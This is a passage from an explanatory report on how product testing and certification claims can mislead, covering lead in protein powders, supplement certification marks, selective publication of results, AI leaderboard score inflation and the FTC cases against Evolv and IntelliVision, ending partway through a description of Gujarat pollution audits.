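Some of this may have been accidental. *Reducing the Risk of Unintentional Doping From Supplements* explains that when a shared production line is poorly cleaned, residues from one product can end up in the next. The cause makes little difference to athletes, because anti-doping rules hold them responsible for whatever is in their bodies, and even a trace can lead to a ban.

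### Lead in protein powders

Whether a supplement passes a contaminant test depends heavily on the safety limit used. For *Protein Powders and Shakes Contain High Levels of Lead*, published in autumn 2025, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports anonymously bought two to four lots of each of 23 popular products and averaged the results. In more than two-thirds of the products, one serving contained more than 0.5 micrograms of lead, the organisation's daily level of concern. On average, plant-based products had nine times as much lead as dairy-based ones.

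The federal government sets no limit for lead in these products. Consumer Reports took its figure from a California warning-label rule with a wide safety margin, because it was the most protective standard available. NSF allows 10 micrograms a day, twenty times as much. The product with the most lead, a powder from Naked Nutrition, contained 7.7 micrograms per serving, so all 23 products would have met NSF's limit for lead at one serving a day. The Council for Responsible Nutrition objected that exceeding a "self-imposed threshold" was not evidence of a safety risk. Consumer Reports says its results are for comparing products and do not identify the point at which lead causes measurable harm.

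At least one result was high even without the stricter limit. A serving of Huel's Black Edition contained 9.2 micrograms of cadmium, another toxic metal, which is more than twice NSF's daily limit of 4.1 micrograms. Huel had told Consumer Reports that its products were well within NSF's levels.

Serving size also affects the ranking. Garden of Life's plant-based powder contained 61 parts of lead per billion, compared with about 24 in Naked Nutrition's powder, but it ranked lower because its serving was 45 grams rather than 315.

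Later tests look more reassuring. Consumer Reports tested five more chocolate powders, and all five met its lead threshold, according to News4Jax's *Consumer Reports tested 5 chocolate protein powders. Here’s what it found* (2026). These were different brands, chosen by readers, so the results don't show that the market had improved within a few months. *Analysis of heavy metal content in protein powders* reports that none of 22 powders sold in Hungary had significant heavy metal content above regulatory limits. But products that worried Consumer Reports could easily have passed in Europe, because it gives the European maximum for lead in supplements as 3,000 parts per billion, while the chocolate and vanilla products in its first round averaged about 17 and 15.

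### Why these samples give no rate for the whole market

Researchers mostly test kinds of products they already have reason to distrust. In an extreme case, *Analysis of 386 alternative medicinal products implicated in liver injury* reports that 34% of the 335 products tested for metals exceeded the World Health Organization's limit for mercury. Doctors had already linked those products to patients' liver damage, so a high figure is unsurprising. Crawford and colleagues warn that their 44 weight-loss products cannot represent the wider US market, or even what shops at other bases sell.

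The melatonin studies come closer to measuring a rate, though only for one ingredient. Cohen's team tried to buy every gummy brand added to the database in a given year, and the FDA researchers drew their 110 products from a list of 199 they had compiled through online searches like those a shopper might make. None of these studies randomly sampled all supplements, which would have included plain vitamin C and calcium. Those might do much better than fat burners.

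The choice of sample affects how a shopper should interpret a badge. Labels were accurate on 18% of the weight-loss products from the bases and 43% of the immune-health products. In the earlier example of a strict certifier, a product with the badge had a 69% chance of being sound at a base rate of 18%. The chance would be 88% at a base rate of 43%.

Many of the studies also tested only one sample of each product, which may have come from an unusually good or bad lot. Jagim and colleagues cite a study of nine products from military bases in which caffeine content varied widely over nine months.

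These results also cannot show that certification works. None of the 104 products in Crawford's three samples had a recognised certification seal, so certified and uncertified products cannot be compared. Crawford and colleagues nevertheless write that a reputable third party's seal is the only way to know that a label is accurate. Buyers may indeed have no better guide, but certified products might also have failed the same tests.

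A fair comparison would need similar products with and without a certification mark. Of the 44 weight-loss products, 17 listed more than 200 milligrams of caffeine per serving, which is above the limit in the NSF/ANSI 173 standard, so they could not have been certified under it even if their labels were accurate. If certified products did better than these, part of the difference could come from the kinds of product that certifiers accept.

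## How supplement certification marks work, and whether they predict quality

A certification mark is a logo that a certifier owns and licenses to products that meet its published standard. According to *Development of a screener to assess athlete risk behavior*, certification programmes cover only 4% to 12% of the supplements on the market. The marks differ in what the certifier tests for, how many lots it tests and where it gets its samples, so some are much better evidence than others of what is in a bottle.

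### One product's route to a mark

The USP Verified mark belongs to the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), an organisation that has worked on the quality of medicines for more than 200 years. USP's *FAQs* describe the process. If the maker of a 200-milligram magnesium capsule wants the mark, USP staff first assess the maker's quality system. They then visit the factory and check every stage from the arrival of raw materials to the shipping of finished bottles. Next, they read the manufacturing and quality-control records for specific lots. Finally, they test samples in a laboratory to check that the capsules contain the labelled amount of magnesium and dissolve properly, and that contaminants such as heavy metals, pesticides and microbes are within limits.

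A bad result does not necessarily end the application. USP staff work with the maker to resolve problems found in testing, so a marked product may have met the standard only after changes. USP gives the results to the maker but does not publish them, so a shopper cannot find out whether a product passed easily.

The maker also needs a licence to print the mark. When USP launched the programme, Drug Topics, a magazine for pharmacists, reported that makers would have to sign a licensing agreement and that USP would not disclose the fees. USP then repeats the audit, records review and product tests every year. It takes the bottles for these tests from shop shelves, which makes it harder for a maker to prepare a special batch.

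NSF follows a similar process but also reviews the toxicology of ingredients the maker intentionally included, as NSF's *Supplement and Vitamin Certification* explains. Its experts also review changes of recipe or supplier and may order further tests. A yearly audit covers customer complaints. The Certified for Sport mark requires a third stage, described in NSF's *How to Get Certified*, in which NSF tests production lots for 290 substances that sports organisations ban. NSF lists the tested lots on a website and in an app.

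Only products on NSF's official listing may use its mark, so NSF can withdraw that right by removing a product from the list. (NSF prints this rule on its laboratory reports, with a warning that a report is not a certification.) Bottles already in shops would still carry the mark, and some sellers print a logo they never earned, so the certifier's list is a better guide than the label. The US Anti-Doping Agency's *Athlete Advisory* tells athletes to look up the lot number as well as the product name.

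### Six marks compared

The table covers six of the better-known marks. It draws on the certifiers' own descriptions and on NatMed Pro's *Quality Certifications*, a comparison by a reference service for health professionals.

| Mark | What the tests cover | Lots tested | Where samples come from | Who pays | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USP Verified | Contents, contaminants, dissolving | A sample each year | USP staff, then shops | Seller | No test results |
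| NSF Contents Certified | Contents, contaminants | A sample each year | Shops | Seller | List of certified products |
| NSF Certified for Sport | Contents, contaminants, banned drugs | Contents yearly; drugs by lot, but perhaps not every lot | Production lots and shops | Seller | List of tested lots |
| Informed Choice | Banned drugs | At least three at first, then monthly tests | Seller, then shops | Seller | List of certified products |
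| Informed Sport | Banned drugs | Every lot | Seller, plus blind samples from shops | Seller | List of tested lots |
| ConsumerLab | Contents, contaminants, dissolving | A sample each year | Shops | Subscribers and sellers | A seal; reviews for subscribers |

The NSF and Informed lists include only products that passed. To judge how strict each certifier is, a shopper would also need to know how many products failed.

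NatMed Pro rates the USP, NSF and ConsumerLab marks "comprehensive", though it notes that ConsumerLab does not review factories. It rates both Informed marks "insufficient" because their tests do not confirm what the product contains. Antonio and colleagues, however, say the Informed programmes test for contaminants and label accuracy as well as banned drugs. If NatMed Pro is right, a magnesium capsule with a tenth of the labelled dose could keep its Informed Sport mark as long as it contained no banned drugs.

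Athletes and members of the armed forces have different priorities, because they can lose their careers over a contaminated product. *Essential Features of Third-Party Certification Programs for Dietary Supplements* (Eichner, Coyles and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a certifier should do for them. The statement came from a collaboration between USADA, the US military's medical university, Major League Baseball, the baseball players' union and the martial arts company UFC.

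USADA's *Third-Party Testing Guidance* summarises the main criteria. The certifier should be accredited under ISO 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, and its laboratory under ISO 17025. The certifier should also certify to the NSF/ANSI 173 standard, test rigorously for performance-enhancing drugs and have no conflicts of interest. Jagim and colleagues list further requirements from the statement, including a toxicological review of every ingredient and formula. NSF Certified for Sport came closest to meeting the criteria, unsurprisingly, since NSF had developed the standard they name. For several years it was the only programme that USADA recommended.

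In 2026, after a new review, USADA's *REDUCE your Risk of Testing Positive or Experiencing Adverse Health Effects* added Informed Sport and three other programmes (BSCG Certified Drug Free, Eurofins Clean Sport and TruShield) but excluded Informed Choice. Athletes had asked for a wider choice of certified products, and USADA judged that all five programmes met the "core intent" of the 2019 criteria.

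USADA recommends a mark that NatMed Pro calls insufficient. The two judgements are compatible because athletes and most other shoppers have different concerns. A sprinter can lose a season over a trace of a steroid but not over too little magnesium, which most other shoppers would care about more.

### Why the number of lots matters

Suppose 5% of a product's lots are contaminated and the certifier tests three lots chosen at random. Each has a 95% chance of being clean, so the chance that all three are clean is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The certifier has only a 14% chance of finding the problem. In general, if a share *f* of lots is bad and the certifier tests *k* of them:

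P(at least one bad lot found) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Share of lots that are bad (*f*) | 1 lot tested | 3 lots | 12 lots | 45 lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 11% | 36% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 46% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 93% | over 99% |

Informed Choice tests at least three production batches before certification, according to Antonio and colleagues. Three clean results are weak evidence that a factory is careful, because a product with half its batches contaminated would pass all three tests one time in eight. A certifier that tested one batch a year would need 14 years to have an even chance of finding a problem that affected 5% of batches.

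The formula is optimistic in assuming that the test always detects the problem and that lots are chosen at random. If contamination is unevenly spread through the powder and the laboratory finds it only half the time, the 14% falls to about 7%. A maker that knows which lots are clean and sends in only those will never fail.

Some faults affect nearly every lot. If the recipe calls for too little magnesium, for example, *f* is close to 100% and one test will probably reveal the error. But residue from a badly cleaned machine may affect one lot and miss the next twenty. Yearly testing is therefore more useful than the 5% row suggests for checking contents, but not for detecting stray steroids. A programme for athletes has good reason to spend its money on testing more lots.

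When a certifier tests only some lots, the untested ones go on sale with the same 5% risk as before, unless a failed test leads the maker to fix something. Testing every lot before release lets the certifier stop each bad one, if the test can detect the fault. Informed Sport (2020) says it does this for each flavour and variant of a product. It relies on the company to send in the samples, so it also tests blind samples to check that the lots it received match those sold in shops.

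Eurofins' *Sports Supplement Purity* reports one to four of these blind tests a year. By the same formula, a maker that cheated on 5% of its lots would have a 5% to 19% chance of being caught each year. Eurofins adds that Informed Sport keeps a sample of every batch for the product's shelf life, so investigators can go back to the batch in question if an athlete later fails a drug test.

A laboratory can undo the benefit of testing every lot by mixing the samples. Kendal Mint, a sports nutrition seller, explains in *Informed Sport Certified* that clean lots may dilute the contamination in another lot until the test misses it. If a laboratory combined equal amounts from ten lots, a steroid present in only one of them would fall to a tenth of its original concentration. Informed Sport tests each lot separately.

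Sources disagree about whether NSF tests every lot of the products in its Certified for Sport programme. Eurofins writes that NSF tests every lot for banned substances. BSCG, a rival certifier, says that NSF tests every lot of some products but only one or two lots of others, partly at the client's discretion, and that untested lots may still display the mark. BSCG has an interest in saying so, but its account fits with other evidence. NSF publishes a list of tested lots, which athletes would have less need to consult if every lot with the mark had been tested. USADA's criteria also allow programmes that do not test every lot, as long as athletes can identify the certified ones.

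### What the marks leave out

None of the six programmes requires evidence that a product works. USP rejects tablets that fail to dissolve, since the body cannot absorb them, but a magnesium capsule can dissolve and still do nothing for the person who takes it. In NatMed Pro's comparison, only the lesser-known Empowered By Evidence accreditation requires a clinical trial, and it checks the product's contents through a paper review of the maker's own tests.

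The marks are also a limited guide to safety. USP says that its programme covers only a product's contents, contaminants and manufacture, so a correctly labelled capsule can still interfere with a prescription drug. A full safety assessment would also cover side effects, interactions with medicines and conditions that make a supplement dangerous.

Some products are difficult to certify because there is no agreed standard for what they should contain. USP works from monographs, which are published standards for an ingredient's identity, strength and purity, and Alschuler notes that most supplement ingredients have no USP monograph. Natural Medicines' *Third-party testing on the rise* (2019) reported that USP mostly verified vitamins and minerals at the time, along with a few other products such as fish oil, glucosamine and melatonin. USP did not cover herbs or probiotics, so an elderberry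 capsule would not have carried its mark, however good the product was. NSF did test herbs. The gap in USP's coverage is unfortunate because plant extracts were often missing from the immune-health supplements in Crawford's study.

Laboratories can also miss hazards that they don't test for. NSF screens for 290 banned substances, Informed Sport for more than 250 and BSCG, according to Antonio and colleagues, for more than 500 compounds. A shorter list could still be more useful if it included more of the drugs that turn up in supplements. Jagim and colleagues point out that certifiers cannot always test for everything on the World Anti-Doping Agency's list, which changes every year. A chemist who slightly alters a known stimulant may produce a drug that isn't on any list yet. Screening for sports drugs also doesn't protect against poisonous plants such as yellow oleander.

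### A pass depends on the limit

Even when certifiers test for the same contaminant, they may set different limits for it. One serving of the Naked Nutrition powder was within NSF's limit for lead but far above the California level that Consumer Reports used. As Antonio and colleagues explain, the state's Proposition 65 requires sellers to warn customers about products that exceed that level, so the powder could meet NSF's limit and still need a warning label in California.

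The number of servings can also change the answer. Two servings of the same powder would contain 15.4 micrograms, which also exceeds NSF's daily limit of 10. A person trying to gain weight might well have two, whatever daily amount the certifier assumed.

Two parties can also disagree about whether a product meets the same limit, as Huel and Consumer Reports did over NSF's limit for cadmium. Differences between lots might explain this, since metals get into plant protein from the soil and their levels vary with the crop. To settle the disagreement, both sides would have to test the same lots and publish the results for each lot.

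There are similar arguments about limits for banned drugs. BSCG objects that NSF's 2016 guideline set one threshold for reporting a drug and a much higher "maximum allowable level per serving", so NSF could detect a banned drug, report it and still certify the product. To show how little it takes to fail a drug test, BSCG cites a college athlete whose urine contained 50 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of the drug clomiphene per millilitre. BSCG is a competitor of NSF, and the guideline is now ten years old, but the objection matters to athletes because a product "tested for 290 substances" may still contain some of them, within limits that do not appear on the label.

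### Are marked products better?

Few researchers have directly compared marked and unmarked supplements. In 2013, Erin LeBlanc and colleagues tested vitamin D pills and found that many were far from the labelled dose. Pills from the one manufacturer with the USP mark were generally closer to it than the rest. This is encouraging, but one manufacturer may not be typical of those with certified products, and it might have made equally accurate pills without certification.

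Certifiers have written some of the expert guidance on certification. Akabas, Vannice and colleagues, who described the main programmes in a nutrition journal, included senior staff from USP and NSF and the president of ConsumerLab. They were well placed to explain the procedures, but they are not an independent source on whether the procedures work.

The most impressive claim for certification comes from USADA, which says that no athlete has ever tested positive because of a product certified by any of its five recommended programmes. But USADA made a clean record a condition of joining the list in 2026, so the five programmes were bound to have one when it chose them. USADA would have excluded an equally careful programme that had one known failure through bad luck. Positive tests after 2026 will be a fairer measure.

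The other difficulty is that a clean record is weaker evidence when there have been few chances to fail. Jagim and colleagues cite data from Norway, where the anti-doping agency identified 192 violations through drug tests between 2003 and 2020. Athletes blamed a supplement in 49 of these, and further investigation supported them in 27. Suppose a tenth of the supplements athletes took were certified, and these were no safer than the others. The chance that none of the 27 cases involved a certified product would be 0.9^27, or about 6%. With 100 cases, the chance would be well under one in ten thousand.

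A clean record across hundreds of traced cases would be strong evidence that certified products carry less risk, but USADA does not give the number of cases behind its claim or the share of athletes who use certified products. Tracing a positive test to a supplement is also hard, and some athletes whose positive tests did come from supplements may have failed to prove it. USADA says only that certification reduces the risk. It warns that an athlete who tests positive because of a certified product would probably still face some penalty, though a much smaller one.

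If marked products are better, certification may have improved them. USP's auditors look for weaknesses in the factory, and the maker must meet the requirements before using the mark. But careful makers may be more likely to apply, as Spence's theory of signalling predicts, and their products would have been good without certification. The kinds of product that certifiers accept could also add to the difference.

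A shopper choosing between two bottles of magnesium doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the mark is useful if products that carry it are more often sound. The explanation matters a great deal to a retailer thinking of requiring a mark from every supplier, since careless makers will improve only if certification changes how they work. Evidence that the makers who volunteered have good products would not show that certification has this effect.

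Because so few products are certified, a missing mark is weak evidence of an inaccurate label in either case. Suppose that 43% of all products had accurate labels, as in the immune-health sample, and that 8% had a mark, all of them accurately labelled. An unmarked product would still have a 38% chance of an accurate label.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing products before and after certification and comparing them with similar products whose makers never applied. If the certified products improved and the others did not, certification probably caused the improvement. Certifiers could also release the results of applicants that failed at first, so that researchers could count how many makers fixed the fault and how many kept selling the product without a mark.

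## How "tested" becomes an advertising claim

Most supplements carry no certification mark, but their sellers can still print "tested" on the label. The word may refer to a full analysis of the lot being sold, or to one check on a barrel of powder a year earlier. There may be no identifiable third party behind the claim, as with the "quality tested" seals in the military-base study.

### True statements that leave something out

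Suppose the maker of the 200-milligram magnesium capsules sends one bottle to a laboratory, which measures 198 milligrams. The maker posts the certificate of analysis on its website under the words "lab tested for potency" and leaves it there while selling the next twelve lots, which nobody has tested. The statement is true, but many shoppers will assume it covers the bottle they are buying.

The maker could also test the magnesium powder before filling the capsules. "Made with lab-tested magnesium" would then be accurate even if the filling machine put in half the intended amount. An ingredient test is especially weak evidence of what the finished capsules contain when the ingredient can break down during manufacturing.

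Broad words cause a similar problem. If the laboratory tested only for lead, "tested for purity" overstates the result, since a shopper may think that "pure" also rules out pesticides, bacteria and hidden drugs. A basic identity test of the finished product can also be too narrow, because it checks only whether an ingredient is present, not how much.

### Creatine gummies

Creatine is a popular supplement for athletic performance, traditionally sold as a powder and now also as gummies. SuppCo, the company behind the badge that relies on accredited laboratories, bought five powders and six gummies and had one of those laboratories test them. According to SuppCo's *Creatine Reality Check*, all five powders passed, but four of the six gummies contained almost no creatine. A customer would have had to eat 800 gummies from DivinusLabs or 2,000 from Happyummmm to get the usual 5 grams. The laboratory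 found no creatine in the gummies from EcoWise and Vidabotan. SuppCo says the DivinusLabs and Happyummmm gummies had just enough creatine to pass a basic identity test.

EcoWise had advertised "certified" test results in its own online shop, so SuppCo tested a second package from a different lot. That package also contained no creatine. SuppCo does not explain what EcoWise's results covered. They might have come from another lot, from the raw ingredient or from a laboratory that made a mistake, but such results would not have helped a customer who bought either package.

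Few customers seem to have noticed anything wrong. The four failed products had strong reviews on Amazon and together sold about 50,000 units there in a month.

SuppCo sells product ratings, so it benefits when shoppers worry about quality, and it chose cheap, popular brands rather than a random sample. But NOW, a supplement manufacturer, had already found similar problems. Natural Products Insider's *NOW tests creatine gummies, finding almost half to be severely understrength* reports that five of 12 brands contained less creatine than their labels claimed, and the other seven contained more. NOW also has an interest in the results because it competes with other brands.

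All five products that failed NOW's tests contained creatinine, which forms when creatine breaks down. This can happen during or after manufacturing, so a test of the original powder would not detect it. But Nutraceuticals World (2024) reports that in some products the creatine and creatinine together still fell short of the labelled amount, which suggests that the makers had not put in enough creatine.

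NOW normally asks outside laboratories to confirm its findings, but none of those it uses said they could test these gummies. Such gummies do seem hard to test. NutraIngredients' *Are creatine gummies a viable delivery format?* (2025) reports that pectin, which makes some gummies set, contains fibres and carbohydrates that interfere with the measurement. A laboratory that has not adapted its method to the recipe will usually measure less creatine than the gummies contain. This interference probably does not explain SuppCo's near-zero results, since the same round of testing found full doses in two other gummies, though their recipes may have differed.

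A maker may have a good reason to reject a failed test and try another laboratory if its gummy is sound, but the maker of a poor gummy can give the same reason. Shoppers will see only the result the maker chooses to publish.

### Reporting only the best result

If sellers can hide failed tests, a published pass means less the more often they tried. Let *p* be the chance that a poor product passes any one test, and *n* the number of tests. If the results are independent, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

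P(at least one pass) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.2 and five tests, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the seller has about a 67% chance of getting at least one passing result to advertise.

| Chance of passing one test (*p*) | 1 test | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

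A seller that tests more often and publishes only its best result is more likely to get a flattering one. The formula for this probability is the same as the one for a certifier's chance of catching a contaminated lot, which rises as it tests more lots.

A pass is weaker evidence when sellers can test repeatedly and publish only the passes. Suppose 43% of products are sound, a sound product passes any one test 95% of the time, and an unsound one passes 20% of the time. If every seller tests once, Bayes' rule gives a product with a pass a 78% chance of being sound. If every seller tests five times and publishes any pass, that chance drops to 53%, because about two-thirds of the unsound products also get a pass. The certificate looks the same in both cases, and a shopper cannot correct for the unpublished failures without knowing how many tests the seller ran.

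Repeated testing works best for borderline products, where quality varies between lots or laboratories get different results. A gummy without creatine should fail every competent test, however many the seller buys. The seller of a borderline product may not even think of repeated testing as cheating, since it is easy to believe that the laboratory with the bad result made a mistake.

A tester can prevent this by choosing the samples itself and publishing the failures. *Half of Top-Selling Supplements Don’t Contain What’s on the Label* (Small, 2026) reports that SuppCo's certification programme, launched in March 2026, buys products anonymously and publishes all the results.

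### Picking the best AI score

AI developers often publish scores rather than passes, but selecting the best score has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) raised this problem in a study of the public ranking Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. The paper reported that a few large companies had tested many variants privately and could then publish only the best, which gave them more chances at a lucky score than a developer that entered a single model. Its most striking example was Meta, which tested variants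 this way before releasing its Llama 4 models.

The operators replied that any developer could test unreleased models, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. Their reply addresses access, but a rule open to everyone can still inflate the scores of the companies that use it most.

Testing many variants is also a normal part of development, and users gain when the developer releases one that really is better. Scoring the chosen variant again on new votes would remove the benefit of a lucky first result, and publishing the number of variants tested would let readers take that luck into account. Readers also need to know whether the tested model is the one they can use, which was a separate complaint about Llama 4.

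### Seals that sellers award themselves

Some sellers use a seal without any outside test. In 2011, the FTC took action against Tested Green, a company that sold environmental certifications to businesses. The agency alleged that Tested Green never examined its customers and certified any that paid. Tested Green also advertised endorsements from two associations without disclosing that its owner ran them.

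The paint company Benjamin Moore put a "Green Promise" seal on its products. In a 2017 case, the FTC alleged that the company had not made clear that it awarded the seal itself. A company's own standard can be demanding, but buyers are likely to assume that a seal comes from someone else, and they may give it more weight than the company's advertising.

### Evolv's "third party validation"

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, had an outside party test its AI weapons scanner, Express. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects as people walk through. Evolv advertised that Express could distinguish weapons from personal items such as phones, so visitors would not have to empty their pockets. According to the FTC, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners by the time of its 2024 complaint.

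A school soon learns how often a scanner raises false alarms, but usually nobody finds out when the scanner misses a knife. An outside test was therefore valuable to Evolv. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS⁴) at the University of Southern Mississippi tried out Evolv's Express scanner at a soccer match in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. Three security professionals, whom Evolv had not chosen, rated the scanner on a scale from 0 to 3.

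NCS⁴ published its report in March 2022 and gave an overall score of 2.84. In a post on its website, Evolv called the results "third party validation" and described NCS⁴ as "a trusted, fully independent third party".

IPVM, a research company that covers security technology, later obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, a draft agreement named Evolv as the sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs estimated the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS⁴ luncheons listed at $10,000 each. The public report mentioned none of these payments.

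Evolv also helped decide what the test would measure. It wrote several drafts of the criteria and delivered the last one the day before the test. When an NCS⁴ director found the list "a bit on the short side", he suggested adding features that Evolv often showed in demonstrations. Evolv disclosed some of this involvement in its press release, which said the criteria were developed "in cooperation with the NCS4".

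The scanner did worse than Evolv had hoped, and the report then went through at least 14 drafts. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that in one draft, an Evolv employee deleted the low score for knives and the finding that they "were not consistently detected". Evolv and NCS⁴ ended up with a 25-page public version and a 52-page private one. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that IPVM got the private version because someone released it by mistake in response to a public records request.

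| Subject | Private report, 52 pages | Public report, 25 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Large knives | Score of 1.3; scanner missed 42% in 24 walkthroughs | No separate score |
| Micro-compact pistols | 92% detected, below the required rate | No separate score |
| Detection of ferrous (iron-containing) weapons | Eight separate results | One average score, 2.7 |
| Evaluators' advice on knives | Tell potential customers about the results | Left out |

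IPVM puts the detection rate for knives at 53%, but the BBC's figures imply 58%, the rate that NBC Chicago also gives.

The public score of 2.7 hid the result for knives. If knives scored 1.3 and the eight results averaged 2.7, the other seven averaged about 2.9. The overall score was even less informative, because it covered 41 areas, many unrelated to detecting weapons. Evolv received a perfect score for a red icon that appears when a tablet loses its connection, and IPVM says this counted as much as finding knives. If all 41 areas had equal weight, Evolv would still have received about 2.81 overall with a zero for knives.

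NCS⁴ told IPVM that Evolv had not edited the report directly, that the tracked changes were only a way of collecting feedback, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. NCS⁴ did resist one request, leaving in a score of 2.3 for the scanner's audible signals after Evolv's marketing chief asked the day before publication whether it could be deleted. NCS⁴ also said that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which contradicts the phrase Evolv used to promote this one.

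Evolv did not dispute the private report's findings. It argued that publishing them would help people get weapons past the scanner, and it offered the full report to security professionals who signed a non-disclosure agreement. That is a good reason to conceal which types of knives the scanner missed, but a weaker reason to conceal that it missed 42% of the knives, which BBC News reported without naming the types. A school official who saw only the high score would also have had little reason to ask for the full report.

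In March 2022, the same month the public report came out, the school board in Utica, New York, bought the scanners for 13 schools, according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. That October, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that the scanner had reportedly failed to detect. When officials made the scanner more sensitive, its false alarm rate rose to 50%, according to the FTC. No published account shows that the board relied on the NCS⁴ report, but the report's longer version had warned about this kind of weapon.

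### The Evolv settlement

The FTC filed its complaint in November 2024. Ferguson (2024) summarises its two counts in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. One concerned false or unsupported claims about how well the scanner worked, and the other concerned Evolv's use of the NCS⁴ report. The agency alleged that Evolv had not disclosed that it had helped design the test, had worked with NCS⁴ to remove negative information and had sponsored luncheons at the centre's conferences.

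A judge approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making misleading claims about its scanners, including claims about "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv must have reliable evidence for its claims, and that evidence must be sufficient in light of all the relevant and reliable evidence. This should make it harder for Evolv to advertise one good result while ignoring several bad ones.

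Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The offer excluded schools that had tried the scanner for at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more units, or had ordered more after using the first ones. So many of the excluded schools had already had some chance to judge the scanner themselves.

Evolv paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the cancellation offer covered about 237 of Evolv's 5,323 installed scanners. Evolv said the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology.

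The second statement is hard to reconcile with the complaint, in which the FTC alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity settings. That allegation concerned the scanner's performance as well as its marketing, though a scanner can be useful without performing as advertised. Evolv has continued to grow, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

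### IntelliVision's claims about bias

A week after the Evolv complaint, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The company had advertised its software as free of gender and racial bias and among the most accurate on the market. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked the evidence to support these claims. The settlement barred the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy, or its performance for different groups of people, and required it to support such claims with competent testing.

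Like "pure" on a supplement label, "free of bias" is a broader claim than a test can support. A tester can measure how often facial recognition software fails to match two photographs of the same person, or wrongly matches photographs of different people, and compare the rates between groups. The results may still depend on the quality of the photographs and the customer's settings. An advertisement that gave the error rates and these conditions would be longer but would tell a buyer much more.

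## Who pays the auditor and who controls the report

Evolv called its tester "fully independent", although Evolv had sponsored the test, helped to write the criteria and commented on drafts of the report. The word is easy to stretch, because an auditor can be free of a seller's influence in one respect and subject to it in another. A buyer can ask about seven things separately:

- who chooses the auditor, since a seller with a free choice can avoid the strict ones;
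- who pays;
- whether the pay depends on the result, either directly or because a kind report brings more work;
- who sets the scope, meaning which questions the auditor asks and which it leaves alone;
- who supplies access to the factory, the records or the AI model;
- who may edit the report or keep it from the public;
- who checks the auditor's own work.

Supplement marks do well on some of these and badly on others. The maker of the magnesium capsules chooses and pays its certifier, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues call "auditee pays". But if the maker chooses NSF, it can't pick which bottles NSF buys in shops, and withholding payment won't keep it on NSF's list after a failure.

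### The next contract

Many contracts fix the auditor's fee in advance, so the auditor is paid the same whether the report is favorable or not. This doesn't remove the pressure to report favorably, because the auditor may still want next year's contract.

Suppose an auditor would lose one client by giving it an honest bad report, but would lose every client if caught giving a false report. That one client provides a share *s* of the auditor's profit, and the chance of getting caught is *p*. The auditor keeps 1 − *s* of its profit if it reports honestly. If it lies, it keeps 1 − *p* on average, because it keeps everything if it isn't caught and nothing if it is. A false report is therefore more profitable whenever *p* is smaller than *s*.

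A laboratory with 100 equal clients would lose money by lying for one of them if it had a 2% chance of getting caught, while an AI auditor with three equal clients would profit from lying unless the chance were above 33%. The formula measures the financial incentive to lie but doesn't predict what any particular auditor will do, since many would be honest anyway.

Other professions limit this dependence by capping the share of fees that may come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues also want AI audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one developer, but they suspect the cap may have to be higher because so few companies build the most capable models.

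### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors respond to these pressures comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. The safeguards appeared strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports, and a plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

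*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

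The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
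- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

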